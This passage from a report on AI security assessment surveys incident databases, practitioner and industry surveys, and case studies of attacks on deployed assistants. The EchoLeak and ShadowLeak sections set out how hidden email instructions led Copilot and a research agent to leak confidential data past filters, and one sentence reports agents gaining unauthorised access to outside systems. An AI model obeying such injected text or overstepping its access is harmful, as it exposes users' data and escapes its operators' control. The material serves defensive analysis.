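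These ratings are weak evidence because the experts all saw FRAME's ranking before judging it. They may agree with a plausible ranking even if they would have produced a different one themselves. Independent rankings by the experts would have been more convincing, as would carrying out the attacks and comparing the results with the scores.

The success rates are uncertain too. A language model extracted them from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8. More than half of the papers concern computer vision, so estimates for other systems may rely on less similar attacks. The experts also recommended asking how many queries an attack needs. Without that question, the score could change little or not at all if the insurer limited uploads, even though a limit makes model stealing much harder.

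## Attacks on deployed systems and how well research threat models fit them

FRAME and similar methods turn guesses about attackers into scores. One way to check those guesses is to compare them with what attackers have done to deployed AI systems. However, journalists, researchers and vendors wrote most of the public record of these attacks for purposes other than measuring risk.

### What the public record contains

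Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, compare nine public collections. They have since updated the entry counts to July 2026. The largest collection, the OECD's AI incident monitor, had more than 16,600 entries, and the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, had more than 1,500. The two smallest were MITRE's 31 ATLAS case studies and a set of 32 incidents that researchers gathered from anonymous reports.

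Most of the difference comes from what each collection counts. The two databases also cover unethical uses of AI and crimes committed with it, which don't require an attack on an AI system. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm, such as injury or damage to property. Under this definition, a flaw that nobody has exploited is only a vulnerability. The AI Incident Database also accepts alleged harms and near misses. Another repository, AIAAIC, defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes, so an attack that the victim keeps secret doesn't count.

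Counts from a single collection can also mislead. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* gives 5,499 reports in the AI Incident Database in March 2026 but only 1,366 distinct incidents, because several reports often cover the same event. It also gives 40 public entries for the AI Vulnerability Database, which is hard to reconcile with the more than 1,500 that Bieringer and colleagues give for July. Either the database grew very quickly or the two sources counted different things.

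Most of the nine collections rely on media articles rather than reports from the organisations affected. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that ATLAS draws on red-team demonstrations as well as real cases. Its case studies are therefore better evidence of which attacks are possible than of which are common. CVE entries record flaws whether or not anyone has used them in an attack.

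Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report of an attack on an AI agent should contain. They cite CVE entries from 2025 and 2026 for flaws in products such as GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, but say that AI security has produced relatively few documented operational incidents. They put the recent cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside systems in a separate category, because the AI was the intruder, not the target.

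Many recorded attacks did not exploit anything the model had learned. Foundjem and colleagues classify most of the cases they took from the AI Incident Database as traditional attacks, and list the attacker's knowledge of the model as "N/A".

### EchoLeak and three other cases

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have access to. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal data from those files by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack in four steps:

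1. The email's instructions read like a normal request to the human recipient, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts did not flag them. They also told Copilot not to mention the email.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the instructions. It put confidential text into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links, but its filter missed a format that puts the address on a separate line.
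3. The instructions turned the link into an image. The employee's software loads images automatically, so nobody had to click.
4. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites. The researchers got round it with an approved Microsoft Teams address that fetches other web pages on request, and this passed the confidential text to their server.

EchoLeak entered through the application layer and broke confidentiality. Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated the attack and reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details came out in June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production system, which overstates what happened. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 on CVSS, while the US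 National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

A conventional audit could have found parts of this chain. Reddy and Gujral match the steps to standard controls, such as least privilege and limits on information flow. A tester who tried every link format would have found the gap in the filter, and a trusted address that fetches any other address is a familiar web flaw. But both flaws look minor unless an attacker can control what Copilot writes, and a conventional audit does not test whether a politely worded email can give an attacker that control.

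ShadowLeak, another demonstration from 2025, attacked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account, through its application layer. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an email with visually hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and send it to the attacker's web address. The request went out from the agent's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software could miss it entirely, and an audit of the employer's own computers would have found nothing wrong with them. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June and had a fix by early August, and there is no public evidence of victims.

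MCPoison, a flaw in the AI code editor Cursor, was much closer to an ordinary bug. Cursor connects to outside tools through configuration files that the user has to approve. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) explain in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* that after one approval, a poisoned configuration could repeatedly run an attacker's code on the developer's machine. This is also an application-layer flaw, and no attack on a victim is on record. A conventional code review would probably have found it, because reviewers know to check whether an approval still applies after the approved item changes.

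The attempts to fool ID.me's face verification were real attacks that entered through the physical layer when people held masks or pictures up to a camera, although deepfakes don't need a physical object. The company's count covers only the attempts it noticed, so it omits any that succeeded undetected. A conventional audit would have examined the servers and the customer database, and would have had no reason to test the camera with masks.

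### What 271 practitioners said about access

Four cases cannot show how many systems are open to attack. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 industrial practitioners about how much access outsiders had to their AI systems. The researchers recruited them between April and July 2023 through social media, Slack communities and direct messages, and did not pay them. Of the 271, 201 answered every question, and just over half had models in production. Each described one project and said whether its training data, model parameters, inputs and outputs were accessible to third parties, under access control or not accessible at all.

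Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the access needed for six types of attack: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, membership inference and property inference. Property inference uses a model's weights to deduce a general characteristic of its training data, such as the proportion of women in it.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Respondents whose system gives third parties this access |
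|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Model and inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Inputs, often outputs too | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Property inference | Model weights | 4.8% |

The most common arrangement, at 32.8 per cent, let outsiders only submit inputs and see outputs. Another 25.1 per cent gave outsiders no access.

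Grosse and colleagues say that all six threat models apply in practice, meaning that none of the six attacks has a share of zero. This finding concerns only access, not whether anyone had attacked these systems or whether an attack would have worked.

Their second finding is that researchers often assume attackers can do more than is realistic. In the research surveys they used, 20 of 32 backdoor papers altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, as did 13 poisoning papers. Few practitioners had systems that fit this assumption. An outsider might tamper with data that a company collects from public sources, but 30.3 per cent of respondents used no such data and 20.4 per cent used it for less than a tenth of their training set. Fewer than 10.7 per cent were in the range that researchers studied most.

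A model can still be poisoned when outsiders cannot access its training data. Of the respondents who said that outsiders had no such access, about 17 per cent had taken more than half of their training data from public sources. Of all respondents, 48.1 per cent fine-tuned third-party models, which could already contain a backdoor.

Query limits show a similar mismatch. Of all respondents, 36.5 per cent allowed outsiders no queries, about 15.5 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and about the same share set no limit. Only 13.3 per cent set a limit of 100 or more. Yet the attacks in eight of the 11 black-box evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and those in 25 of the 40 model-stealing papers needed between 100 and 100,000.

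This mismatch matters less than it seems, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system with no limit. The shares of systems that allow at least 1,000 queries add up to about 24 per cent. Lowering the requirement to 100 queries raises this only to about 29 per cent. Grosse and colleagues put the share open to an evasion attack with fewer than 100 queries at between 28.8 and 44.4 per cent, depending on whether the attack also works within the tightest limits. Most of the remaining systems are safe from it because they accept no outside queries.

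Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, so the comparison for poisoning also looks less reassuring. A company that takes 1 per cent of a very large training set from the web may therefore be exposed, even though most papers assumed a far larger share.

The questionnaire probably also understates exposure because Grosse and colleagues use "third party" to mean anyone at all, and group a company's clients with its employees. The motor insurer could truthfully answer that its classifier is under access control, because only policyholders can log in to the app, but the fraudulent policyholder and the garage owner both have legitimate access. The answers are also self-reported, so they cover only the routes practitioners knew about.

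The sample skews towards Europe and North America. Grosse and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and the respondents were volunteers. The researchers also did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The results therefore provide little evidence about applications built on a third party's language model, which is where prompt injection occurs.

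Grosse and colleagues tested 56 possible relationships, correcting for multiple comparisons, and found no significant link between respondents' knowledge of AI security and any of the access measures. They suggest that business models or the type of application may determine who gets access. The insurer, for instance, lets policyholders upload photos because its product depends on them.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

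Access shows what an attacker could do, but not what he would choose to do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, argue that actual attackers use simple tactics, while thousands of research papers study powerful algorithms. The six authors came from two universities and from Meta, Norton and the security firm Robust Intelligence. They present three case studies from industry, one of which examines 100 phishing pages built to evade detection. A later talk by two of them covered 11 evasion tactics that phishers use, according to Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*

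Attackers mostly choose the method that gives the best return for their effort. A policyholder who wants to defraud a car insurer could spend weeks computing a pattern that makes a scratch look severe to the insurer's damage classifier. He could also photograph a neighbour's wrecked car of the same model and colour, which takes five minutes, needs no knowledge of machine learning and would probably fool a human adjuster too.

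Researchers make the same argument about network intrusion detection, where a model looks for signs of an attack in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can neither see such a model's gradients nor query it freely. Attackers also cannot change traffic features as freely as pixels, because the features are closely related to each other. That paper and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) both say there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. Both take the claim from work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so the repetition adds no new evidence.

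An attacker can search for a weakness without computing a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the one that works best and repeats the process. This is slower than following the gradient, but it can lead to the same weakness. A gradient-based test may therefore be realistic even if real attackers don't compute gradients, because it may find much sooner a weakness that an attacker with enough attempts would eventually find.

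Language-model applications weaken the argument further, because the simple attack is now an attack on the model. EchoLeak required some clever web engineering, but the attacker controlled Copilot with a few sentences of English, without being able to query it or see its answers. A Microsoft customer could have truthfully told Grosse and colleagues that outsiders had neither kind of access, and still have been vulnerable to a single email. Huang and colleagues report that Microsoft's security response centre considers indirect prompt injection one of the most prevalent techniques in real incidents. Without a published count, outsiders can't tell how many of those incidents were attacks and how many were flaws reported by researchers.

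These applications also create new routes for older attacks. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models can amplify cross-site scripting. In such an attack, text that the insurer's assistant copies from a letter could run as code in an adjuster's browser.

A single attack can also combine simple and sophisticated methods. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that a white-box attacker may first have to compromise ordinary infrastructure to learn the model's parameters. Pustozerova and colleagues list phishing, credential theft and supply-chain compromise among the methods attackers prefer, and any of these could give an attacker the weights. The figure of 4.1 per cent for systems open to white-box evasion covers only those whose owners publish the model, and excludes those whose model could be stolen.

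Apruzzese and colleagues are probably right about where most organisations should start. The insurer should check for recycled photos and malicious invoices before it pays for a study of printed patterns. But "no evidence of gradients" applies only to attacks that people have found and examined, so it gives little reason to drop robustness tests for a system where one wrong answer could do great harm and an attacker could make thousands of attempts.

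### Why a low count does not show low risk

An attack appears in a public database only if somebody notices it, recognises that the AI system was the target and discloses it, and if the database then picks it up. The number of recorded attacks is therefore a product:

recorded = attacks × share noticed × share recognised × share disclosed × share collected

Suppose that victims notice a tenth of attacks, trace half of those to the AI system and disclose a twentieth of what they trace, and that databases pick up half of the disclosures. Ten recorded attacks would then correspond to 8,000 real ones. If each share were twice as high, ten recorded attacks would correspond to 500. These shares are invented, but nobody has good estimates of the real ones, and fairly small errors in each multiply into a very large error in the total.

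The first share is probably low for some attacks. EchoLeak's victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. Grosse and colleagues asked their respondents to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The average was 50, with a quarter of the answers below about 25 and a quarter above about 75, roughly what random numbers would produce. The researchers judged the answers too uninformative to analyse.

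Evidence can also disappear before anyone looks for it. EU law requires operators of some AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that builds up slowly. The garage owner's training of the insurer's classifier over several quarters might be such an attack.

Disclosure is uneven as well. Researchers know so much about phishing pages partly because criminals have to put them on the public web, where anyone can collect them. A company that finds poisoned records in its training set, however, can remove them and tell nobody. Researchers who promise anonymity hear about cases that the press does not, and an earlier survey of 139 practitioners also turned up incidents. The public record therefore probably overrepresents visible, simple attacks, which would make attackers look less sophisticated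 than they are.

The calculation for the 300 blocked invoices could set an upper limit on the failure rate because the tester knew how many she had sent and would have seen any that got through. Incident databases don't allow the same calculation because nobody knows how many attackers tried, how many succeeded unnoticed, or how many AI systems of each kind were in use.

Even a complete count of past attacks would be a poor guide to future attacks on a new kind of system. Most models in the 2023 survey came before today's agents, which can send emails, run code and make payments. The same flaw does more damage in a system with those powers, and attackers have more reason to look for it. Risk also depends on severity, so a type of attack that has happened only twice can still deserve high priority if another one could expose every customer file.

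None of this shows that there are thousands of hidden attacks. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the count may be low because many companies give outsiders little access to their models. Hidden attacks and limited access may both contribute, but we can't tell from the public record how much each does. An organisation can measure how often it misses attacks on its own system by having a tester run a set of harmless attacks without warning the security team and counting how many the team notices.

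## Industry surveys: how organisations assess AI and how confident they are

Few outsiders see organisations' security tests, so most public knowledge of how they assess their AI comes from surveys. In 2025 and 2026, about a dozen companies and institutions asked security staff what they do to secure AI and how well they think it works. Most of these survey sponsors sell products or services to the people they surveyed. The surveys' headline confidence figures range from 1 to 77 per cent, and much of that variation comes from differences in how the questions were worded.

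### A process to assess AI, or a test of the model

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (January 2026), which draws on 804 respondents, reports the most encouraging result. The share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37 per cent in 2025 to 64 per cent in 2026. Of all organisations in the 2026 survey, 40 per cent review their tools periodically, 24 per cent assess them once, and about a third have no process. The Forum, which gets much of its funding from large companies, calls the increase clear progress towards continuous assurance.

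IANS, a firm that sells research and advice to security leaders, found much less activity when it asked about testing. Together with Artico Search, a recruitment firm, it surveyed 113 chief information security officers (CISOs) in April and May 2026. According to IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), about 71 per cent of organisations had not yet done any adversarial testing of their AI systems, and 37 per cent did not consider such testing a priority.

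Both results can be true. Suppose the motor insurer requires a manager to fill in a form before anyone deploys a new AI tool, stating who supplies it, where the data goes, who can log in and whether the supplier has a security certificate. The insurer could tell the Forum that it has a process, and that it reviews its tools periodically if it sends the form out again every year. But if nobody had tried attacking the tools, for example by sticking a printed pattern on a car door or submitting an invoice with hidden instructions, it would have to tell IANS that it had done no adversarial testing.

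If both percentages held for the same group of organisations, at least 35 per cent of the group (64 minus 29) would have a process but no adversarial test, which is more than half of those with a process. The two surveys asked different people, so this is a rough guide at best. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because a result of 29 per cent from a random sample of 113 would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

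The 29 per cent may still overstate how much organisations test, because typing jailbreaks into a chatbot for an afternoon could count. When IANS asked which controls organisations use, only 16 per cent named AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing, so some of the 29 per cent may have tested once and stopped. IANS also words the result inconsistently. *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, an IANS page that promotes the report, describes the 71 per cent as organisations that have not tested their AI systems "at all". An organisation that had scanned its model server and checked the hash of its base model, but had never attacked the model, would belong in the 71 per cent under the original wording but not under this one.

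Two other surveys used different questions and produced almost the same figure. The SANS Institute (2026), which sells security training, including a course on penetration testing of AI systems, surveyed 536 practitioners for a report sponsored by the security company Backslash. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) lists AI security assessments and penetration tests as the most common governance activity, at 30 per cent. A year earlier, the security vendor SandboxAQ surveyed more than 100 senior security leaders in the US and the EU, and BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports that 28 per cent of organisations had carried out a full AI-specific security assessment. The three results cannot be treated as confirming each other, because a "full assessment" might not include an attack on a model and a penetration test might cover only the server.

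The same problem arises with AI bought from vendors. In the SANS survey, 69 per cent of organisations carry out AI-specific assessments of third parties, yet 47 per cent trust vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit. These figures add up to 116 per cent, so at least 16 per cent of organisations must do both. Bromiley concludes that the assessments in such organisations can only be form-filling. Another possible explanation is that they examine their most important supplier closely and trust the others.

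Money seems to be a minor reason why so few organisations test. For Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), an outside research company surveyed 300 US security executives at firms with at least 3,000 employees in December 2025. Pentera, which sells security testing, commissioned the survey. It asked the executives to pick their two biggest barriers to securing AI. Half picked a lack of expertise, 48 per cent limited visibility into where AI is in use, 36 per cent a lack of dedicated tools, and 30 per cent unclear testing methods. Only 17 per cent picked the budget. In the SANS survey, 54 per cent of practitioners said there are no established frameworks for AI audits, about the same as the year before.

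Adrian Sanabria, an IANS adviser, says that red teaming a company's own generative AI takes a lot of custom work before it is useful. He wants companies to automate it and run it at every deployment, as they do with code tests. These automated tests would show whether an update had made the insurer's assistant easier to steer. They would not replace an adaptive attack, for the same reason that a fixed attack suite doesn't.

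### Which threats worry security staff

Testing may also have a low priority because security staff worry more about how their colleagues use AI than about attackers. The technical publisher and training company O'Reilly Media surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of them counted data leaks through commercial AI tools among their main concerns, and just as many worried about staff trusting unchecked AI output. Only 11 per cent named prompt injection.

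Mike Loukides of O'Reilly considers the 11 per cent too low and cites a study that found hidden text meant to trick AI systems in about 1 per cent of résumés. At that rate, about 100 of every 10,000 invoices the insurer handles would contain hidden instructions. But the respondents were naming their main concerns, and someone whose company has no AI agent has little reason to include prompt injection.

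The World Economic Forum found a similar shift in concern towards data leaks. When asked about generative AI, 34 per cent of its respondents were most concerned about data leaks, up from 22 per cent a year earlier. The share most concerned about attackers' growing capabilities fell from 47 to 29 per cent. An employee can leak data without an attacker by pasting customer files into a chatbot, so some of this concern is not about attacks on AI systems.

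PwC's results seem to point the other way. For its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), the firm questioned 3,934 executives, some from business and some from technology, across 71 countries from May to July 2026. Among those in charge of security, half put attacks on AI systems among their biggest gaps in preparedness, ahead of cloud-related threats (40 per cent), third-party breaches (34 per cent) and ransomware (33 per cent). PwC sells managed security services, and its summary says that such services "have become essential".

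Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, explains that security and technology executives answered this question by ranking their top five gaps. The ranking shows only relative preparedness, because executives can name up to five gaps whether their organisation's defences are good or bad. Half of the executives therefore think that their organisation handles attacks on AI worse than most other threats. This is compatible with O'Reilly's 11 per cent, because people can feel unprepared for an attack that they do not expect.

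PwC also asked security and risk leaders which "AI-enabled attacks" they were least prepared for. Autonomous botnets were chosen by 53 per cent, adversarial attacks by 52 per cent and data poisoning by 52 per cent. The list mixes attacks made with AI, such as botnets under AI control, with attacks on AI, such as adversarial inputs and poisoned data. The press soon stopped distinguishing between the questions. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, reports that 52 per cent called adversarial AI attacks the "biggest" gap. That figure comes from the question on AI-enabled attacks, and the article presents one of five choices as a first choice.

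The SANS survey also mixes different kinds of experience. Practitioners could tick the AI-enabled attack techniques they had "observed or experienced", and 42 per cent ticked adversarial attacks on AI models. That seems far more than the few documented incidents would suggest. Some respondents may have caught attacks that they never disclosed, but "observed" could also cover a conference demonstration or a failed attempt to jailbreak a chatbot. The survey does not separate these cases, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often organisations are attacked.

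PwC says that protecting AI systems "has become" the most significant gap. Its summary compares this year's budgets with last year's, but gives no earlier figure for the preparedness ranking. Readers would need both that figure and the wording of the earlier question to tell how much of any change is real. The number of threats each executive can choose makes a large difference to the results on its own. If executives picked at random from a list of 15 threats, each threat would be in the top five for 33 per cent of them, but in the top three for only 20 per cent. Adding a new threat to the list, or splitting an old one in two, would also change the shares.

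### Existing tools and unsettled ownership

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, and Sounil Yu asked over 300 security professionals how their organisations secure AI, and published the answers in September 2026. The organisations relied most often on existing general-purpose security tools and processes, followed by features from AI and cloud providers, controls they had built themselves, and finally specialised AI security products. Zeltser and Yu name no commercial sponsor, though they use the findings to promote their own planning aid, the AI Defense Matrix, and its accompanying product catalogue.

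Pentera's survey of 300 executives had similar results. 75 per cent said that they cover AI with existing endpoint, cloud, application or API security tools, and 11 per cent said that they had dedicated ones. In the same question, 33 per cent said that they had no technical controls in place for AI. Respondents could choose several answers, and 75 and 33 add up to 108, so at least 8 per cent said both that they use existing tools and that they have no controls. They may have taken "controls for our AI ecosystem" to mean controls made specially for AI. Quoting only the 33 per cent would make these firms look less protected than they are.

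Existing tools protect the software around a model better than the model itself, and controls made for AI are still uncommon. IANS found that only 31 per cent of organisations log and monitor prompts, 19 per cent have defences against prompt injection and 15 per cent filter the model's output. Yet 74 per cent of AI environments take in outside data through APIs, plug-ins or similar connections, which means many receive text that an attacker could have written.

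Zeltser and Yu found that respondents were least likely to have dedicated controls for three assets that make an AI agent work: the software that connects the model to its tools, the data flowing through the agent (prompts and documents), and the credentials it acts with. Yet they most often named the data and the credentials as their greatest worry. For the insurer's assistant, these would be the invoices and the login to the payment system.

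Surveys disagree about who makes these decisions, partly because they ask about different responsibilities:

- Zeltser and Yu asked who was primarily accountable for AI security decisions. The CISO or central security leadership was accountable at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said that several leaders shared the job without a primary owner, and another one in eight said that their organisation had not yet decided.
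- PwC asked about AI governance and risk management in general, and 17 per cent named the CISO or the cyber function. The technology function (29 per cent) and a dedicated AI leader (26 per cent) both came higher.
- Check Point, a security vendor, found that 44 per cent named the CISO or security team as primarily accountable for AI security risk, according to TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds*. Another 40 per cent named a committee and 36 per cent the CIO or IT leadership. These shares add up to 120 per cent, so some respondents must have named more than one "primary" owner.

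None of the three surveys found an arrangement that most organisations share. The arrangement affects what an assessment covers. In the garage owner's attack, a false grade passes from the assistant to the classifier. If the claims department owns the assistant and a data team owns the classifier, each can commission a competent review of its own system, but neither review will cover the grade's path from one to the other.

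In Zeltser and Yu's survey, respondents whose organisations had not decided who was accountable were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. Zeltser infers that many of these organisations have not yet made a deliberate decision about AI security. But the finding depends on a small group, about 38 of the 300 respondents, and a company that has barely started to use AI would have neither an accountable person nor a dedicated control.

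### What "confident" measures

Pentera asked the executives it surveyed how confident they would say they were in defending their AI from cyberattacks if they had to report to their chief executive the next day. Only 1 per cent chose "very confident", which the survey explained as "well-prepared and tested". Another 78 per cent chose "somewhat confident", which meant that the company was addressing the problem but had gaps, and 21 per cent chose "not very confident". An executive who felt very confident but had never run a test had no suitable answer, and few executives who follow security news would deny having gaps.

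SandboxAQ reported in 2025 that 77 per cent of security leaders felt confident of defending against AI threats. If Pentera had combined its "very" and "somewhat" confident executives, it could have reported a similar 79 per cent rather than 1 per cent. A sponsor can present the same answers as a sign of alarm or complacency, depending on which answers it counts as confident.

SandboxAQ's *The AI Security Confidence Gap* interprets the survey result as complacency. It contrasts the 77 per cent who are confident with the 6 per cent of organisations that have "comprehensive AI-native security", and ends by inviting the reader to book a product demonstration. The contrast is evidence of complacency only if confidence without AI-native products is misplaced. An insurer whose ordinary payment rules limit what its assistant can do may have good reason for some confidence without such a product.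 The term "AI threats" is also broad enough to include phishing emails that criminals write with a chatbot.

Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* reports that only 15 per cent of respondents to a NetFoundry survey were very confident that their existing security tools could adequately protect AI deployments, and that CISOs were even less confident. NetFoundry sells a way of giving machines and AI agents verifiable identities on a network. It hopes to replace the existing tools, and its question encourages respondents to doubt them. The 15 per cent also excludes respondents who were fairly confident.

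The questions match different meanings of "confidence", from the perceived level of risk to trust in one's tools.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Result | Kind of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentera | Their ability to defend their AI | 1% very confident, 78% somewhat | Readiness, mixed with whether they have tested |
| SandboxAQ | Their ability to defend against AI threats | 77% confident | Readiness, possibly including attacks made with AI |
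| NetFoundry | Whether existing tools can protect AI | 15% very confident | Trust in tools |
| PwC | The threats they are least prepared for | 50% put attacks on AI in the top five | Readiness compared with other threats |
| IANS and Artico Search | Present AI risk, from 1 to 10 | 3.7 with mature programmes, 7.8 with immature ones | Perceived current risk |
| IANS and Artico Search | Managing AI risk over the next 24 months | Optimistic or pessimistic | Expected future readiness |

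None of the surveys included a question about how much respondents trust their own assessments. Pentera's answer option "well-prepared and tested" comes closest, but a CISO could choose it after a test that missed every important weakness.

IANS and Artico Search are unusual in separating present risk from confidence about the future. IANS (2026) reports that the maturity of the security programme was the strongest predictor of how CISOs rate present risk, but made much less difference to their outlook. CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next 24 months differed from pessimists by only 12 points on maturity. The gaps were wider on leadership and governance. Among optimists, 80 per cent said that senior leaders had a fair or good understanding of AI risk, against 48 per cent of pessimists. Optimists were also more likely to report clearly defined ownership of AI governance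 (74 against 40 per cent) and control of the AI security budget (81 against 50 per cent).

The pattern is plausible, since a CISO can believe that today's controls work and still doubt that her company will pay for the next ones. But the same person rated both the programme and the risk, so a generally cheerful CISO would score maturity high and risk low even if neither score were accurate. No one checked the ratings against a test. The groups are also small. If 50 of the 113 CISOs were optimistic and 30 pessimistic, a gap of 12 points would have a margin of error of more than 20 points, so maturity might matter much more for optimism than it seems to, or not at all.

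IANS presents its survey as an alternative to vendor data. It sells advice to CISOs rather than security software, and Artico Search recruits CISOs, so both benefit if companies conclude that they need better-informed leaders and stronger security teams.

### Does knowing more make people less confident?

SandboxAQ claims that organisations become less confident as they learn more about AI security, citing the lower confidence of technology companies. Other surveys suggest the opposite. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found in research for Google that organisations with mature programmes are more confident. In Pentera's survey, 80 per cent of firms that commission quarterly penetration tests were somewhat or very confident in their AI security, compared with 71 per cent of those that test annually.

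Pentera sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that regular testing reinforces confidence. The 9-point difference between quarterly and annual testers is also within the margin of error, which would be about 10 points even if all 300 firms were split evenly between the two groups. SandboxAQ's comparison is no stronger, since its sample of just over 100 can't include many technology companies, and people who work in technology don't necessarily know about AI security.

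Both claims could be right. Learning how indirect prompt injection works would probably make the insurer's security chief less confident in the assistant, while limiting what it may pay would make her more confident again. A survey can't separate the two effects if it asks only once and measures knowledge and controls by the respondent's industry or her own rating.

Confidence also seems to rise with seniority. Heimdal, a security vendor, surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in the UK and the US. In the US, 29 per cent of top executives and vice-presidents said that their organisation had AI risk under control, against 7 per cent of the mid-level practitioners who manage it. In the UK, the figures were 18 and 11 per cent. Heimdal calls this a divide within organisations, but if the two groups worked for different employers, some of the gap may come from differences between those employers.

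SANS gave leaders and practitioners identically worded questions, so differences in wording can't explain differences in their answers. Fifty per cent of leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk management programme, compared with 36 per cent of practitioners. Bromiley calls this 14-point gap a real difference in perception, but much of it might be due to chance. Only 57 leaders answered, and with a random sample of that size the true gap could be anything from almost nothing to about 28 points. The leaders were also sampled separately and may have worked for larger firms. Bromiley adds that some leaders reported both a formal programme and a policy still in its early stages. The shares reporting each were 50 and 44 per cent, which total less than 100, so they do not by themselves show any overlap.

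If executives are more confident than the people who run the systems, the choice of respondents affects survey results even when the questions are the same. Pentera accepted only executives at vice-president level or above, while most of SANS's respondents were practitioners.

### Who answers these surveys

The effect of the sample is easiest to see on a simple factual question, such as whether a company has an AI policy, where the answers still vary widely. In O'Reilly's survey, nearly three in four organisations had rules for AI use, although fewer than half of the respondents called theirs comprehensive. IANS found that 66 per cent of organisations had a dedicated, stand-alone AI policy, and Check Point found that 45 per cent had documented AI security policies. A survey by the security vendor Darktrace, which appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, found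 that 37 per cent had a formal AI policy.

Wording explains part of this, since informal "rules" are easier to have than a documented security policy. But it can't explain why stand-alone policies are so much more common in IANS's survey than formal ones are in Darktrace's, since a stand-alone policy sounds more demanding. The respondents probably differed too, as a company whose CISO takes part in an AI security benchmark may already have done more about AI security than most.

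Zeltser and Yu both disclose how they found their respondents. Zeltser's *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions* invited anyone whose job includes securing AI to answer ten questions anonymously and pass the survey to a peer. The *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, apparently the form O'Reilly used to collect its results, opens by asking only whether cybersecurity is part of the respondent's job. Pentera used a commercial panel whose members receive invitations by email. People who accept such invitations may be more interested in AI security than their peers, more worried about it or less busy, and nobody knows which effect is largest. The usual margin of error covers only the chance variation from random sampling, so the total uncertainty in such a survey is at least that large.

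Self-selection also complicates comparisons over time. Unless the same organisations answered the Forum's survey in both years, part of the rise from 37 to 64 per cent could come from a change in who took part. The rise is still too large to dismiss, and a real increase would be unsurprising after a year in which companies bought so many AI tools.

Sponsors can also choose which survey results to publicise. An article in The Hacker News by a Pentera director says that most security leaders are struggling to defend AI with unsuitable tools and skills. It reports the lack of expertise and the reliance on older controls, but omits that 55 per cent of the same executives said their AI systems had the same level of controls as the rest of their IT, while 44 per cent said AI was behind. The 55 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because 75 per cent of the executives also said that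 attackers had gained access to their organisation's systems in the previous two years.

Readers can check such claims only if the sponsor publishes the full questions and answers. Pentera does so for its main questions, which made the missing 55 per cent visible. Zeltser and Yu release their data files as well as the survey questions, so another researcher could ask a properly drawn sample the same questions.

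## Academic questionnaires: knowledge, concern and reported attacks

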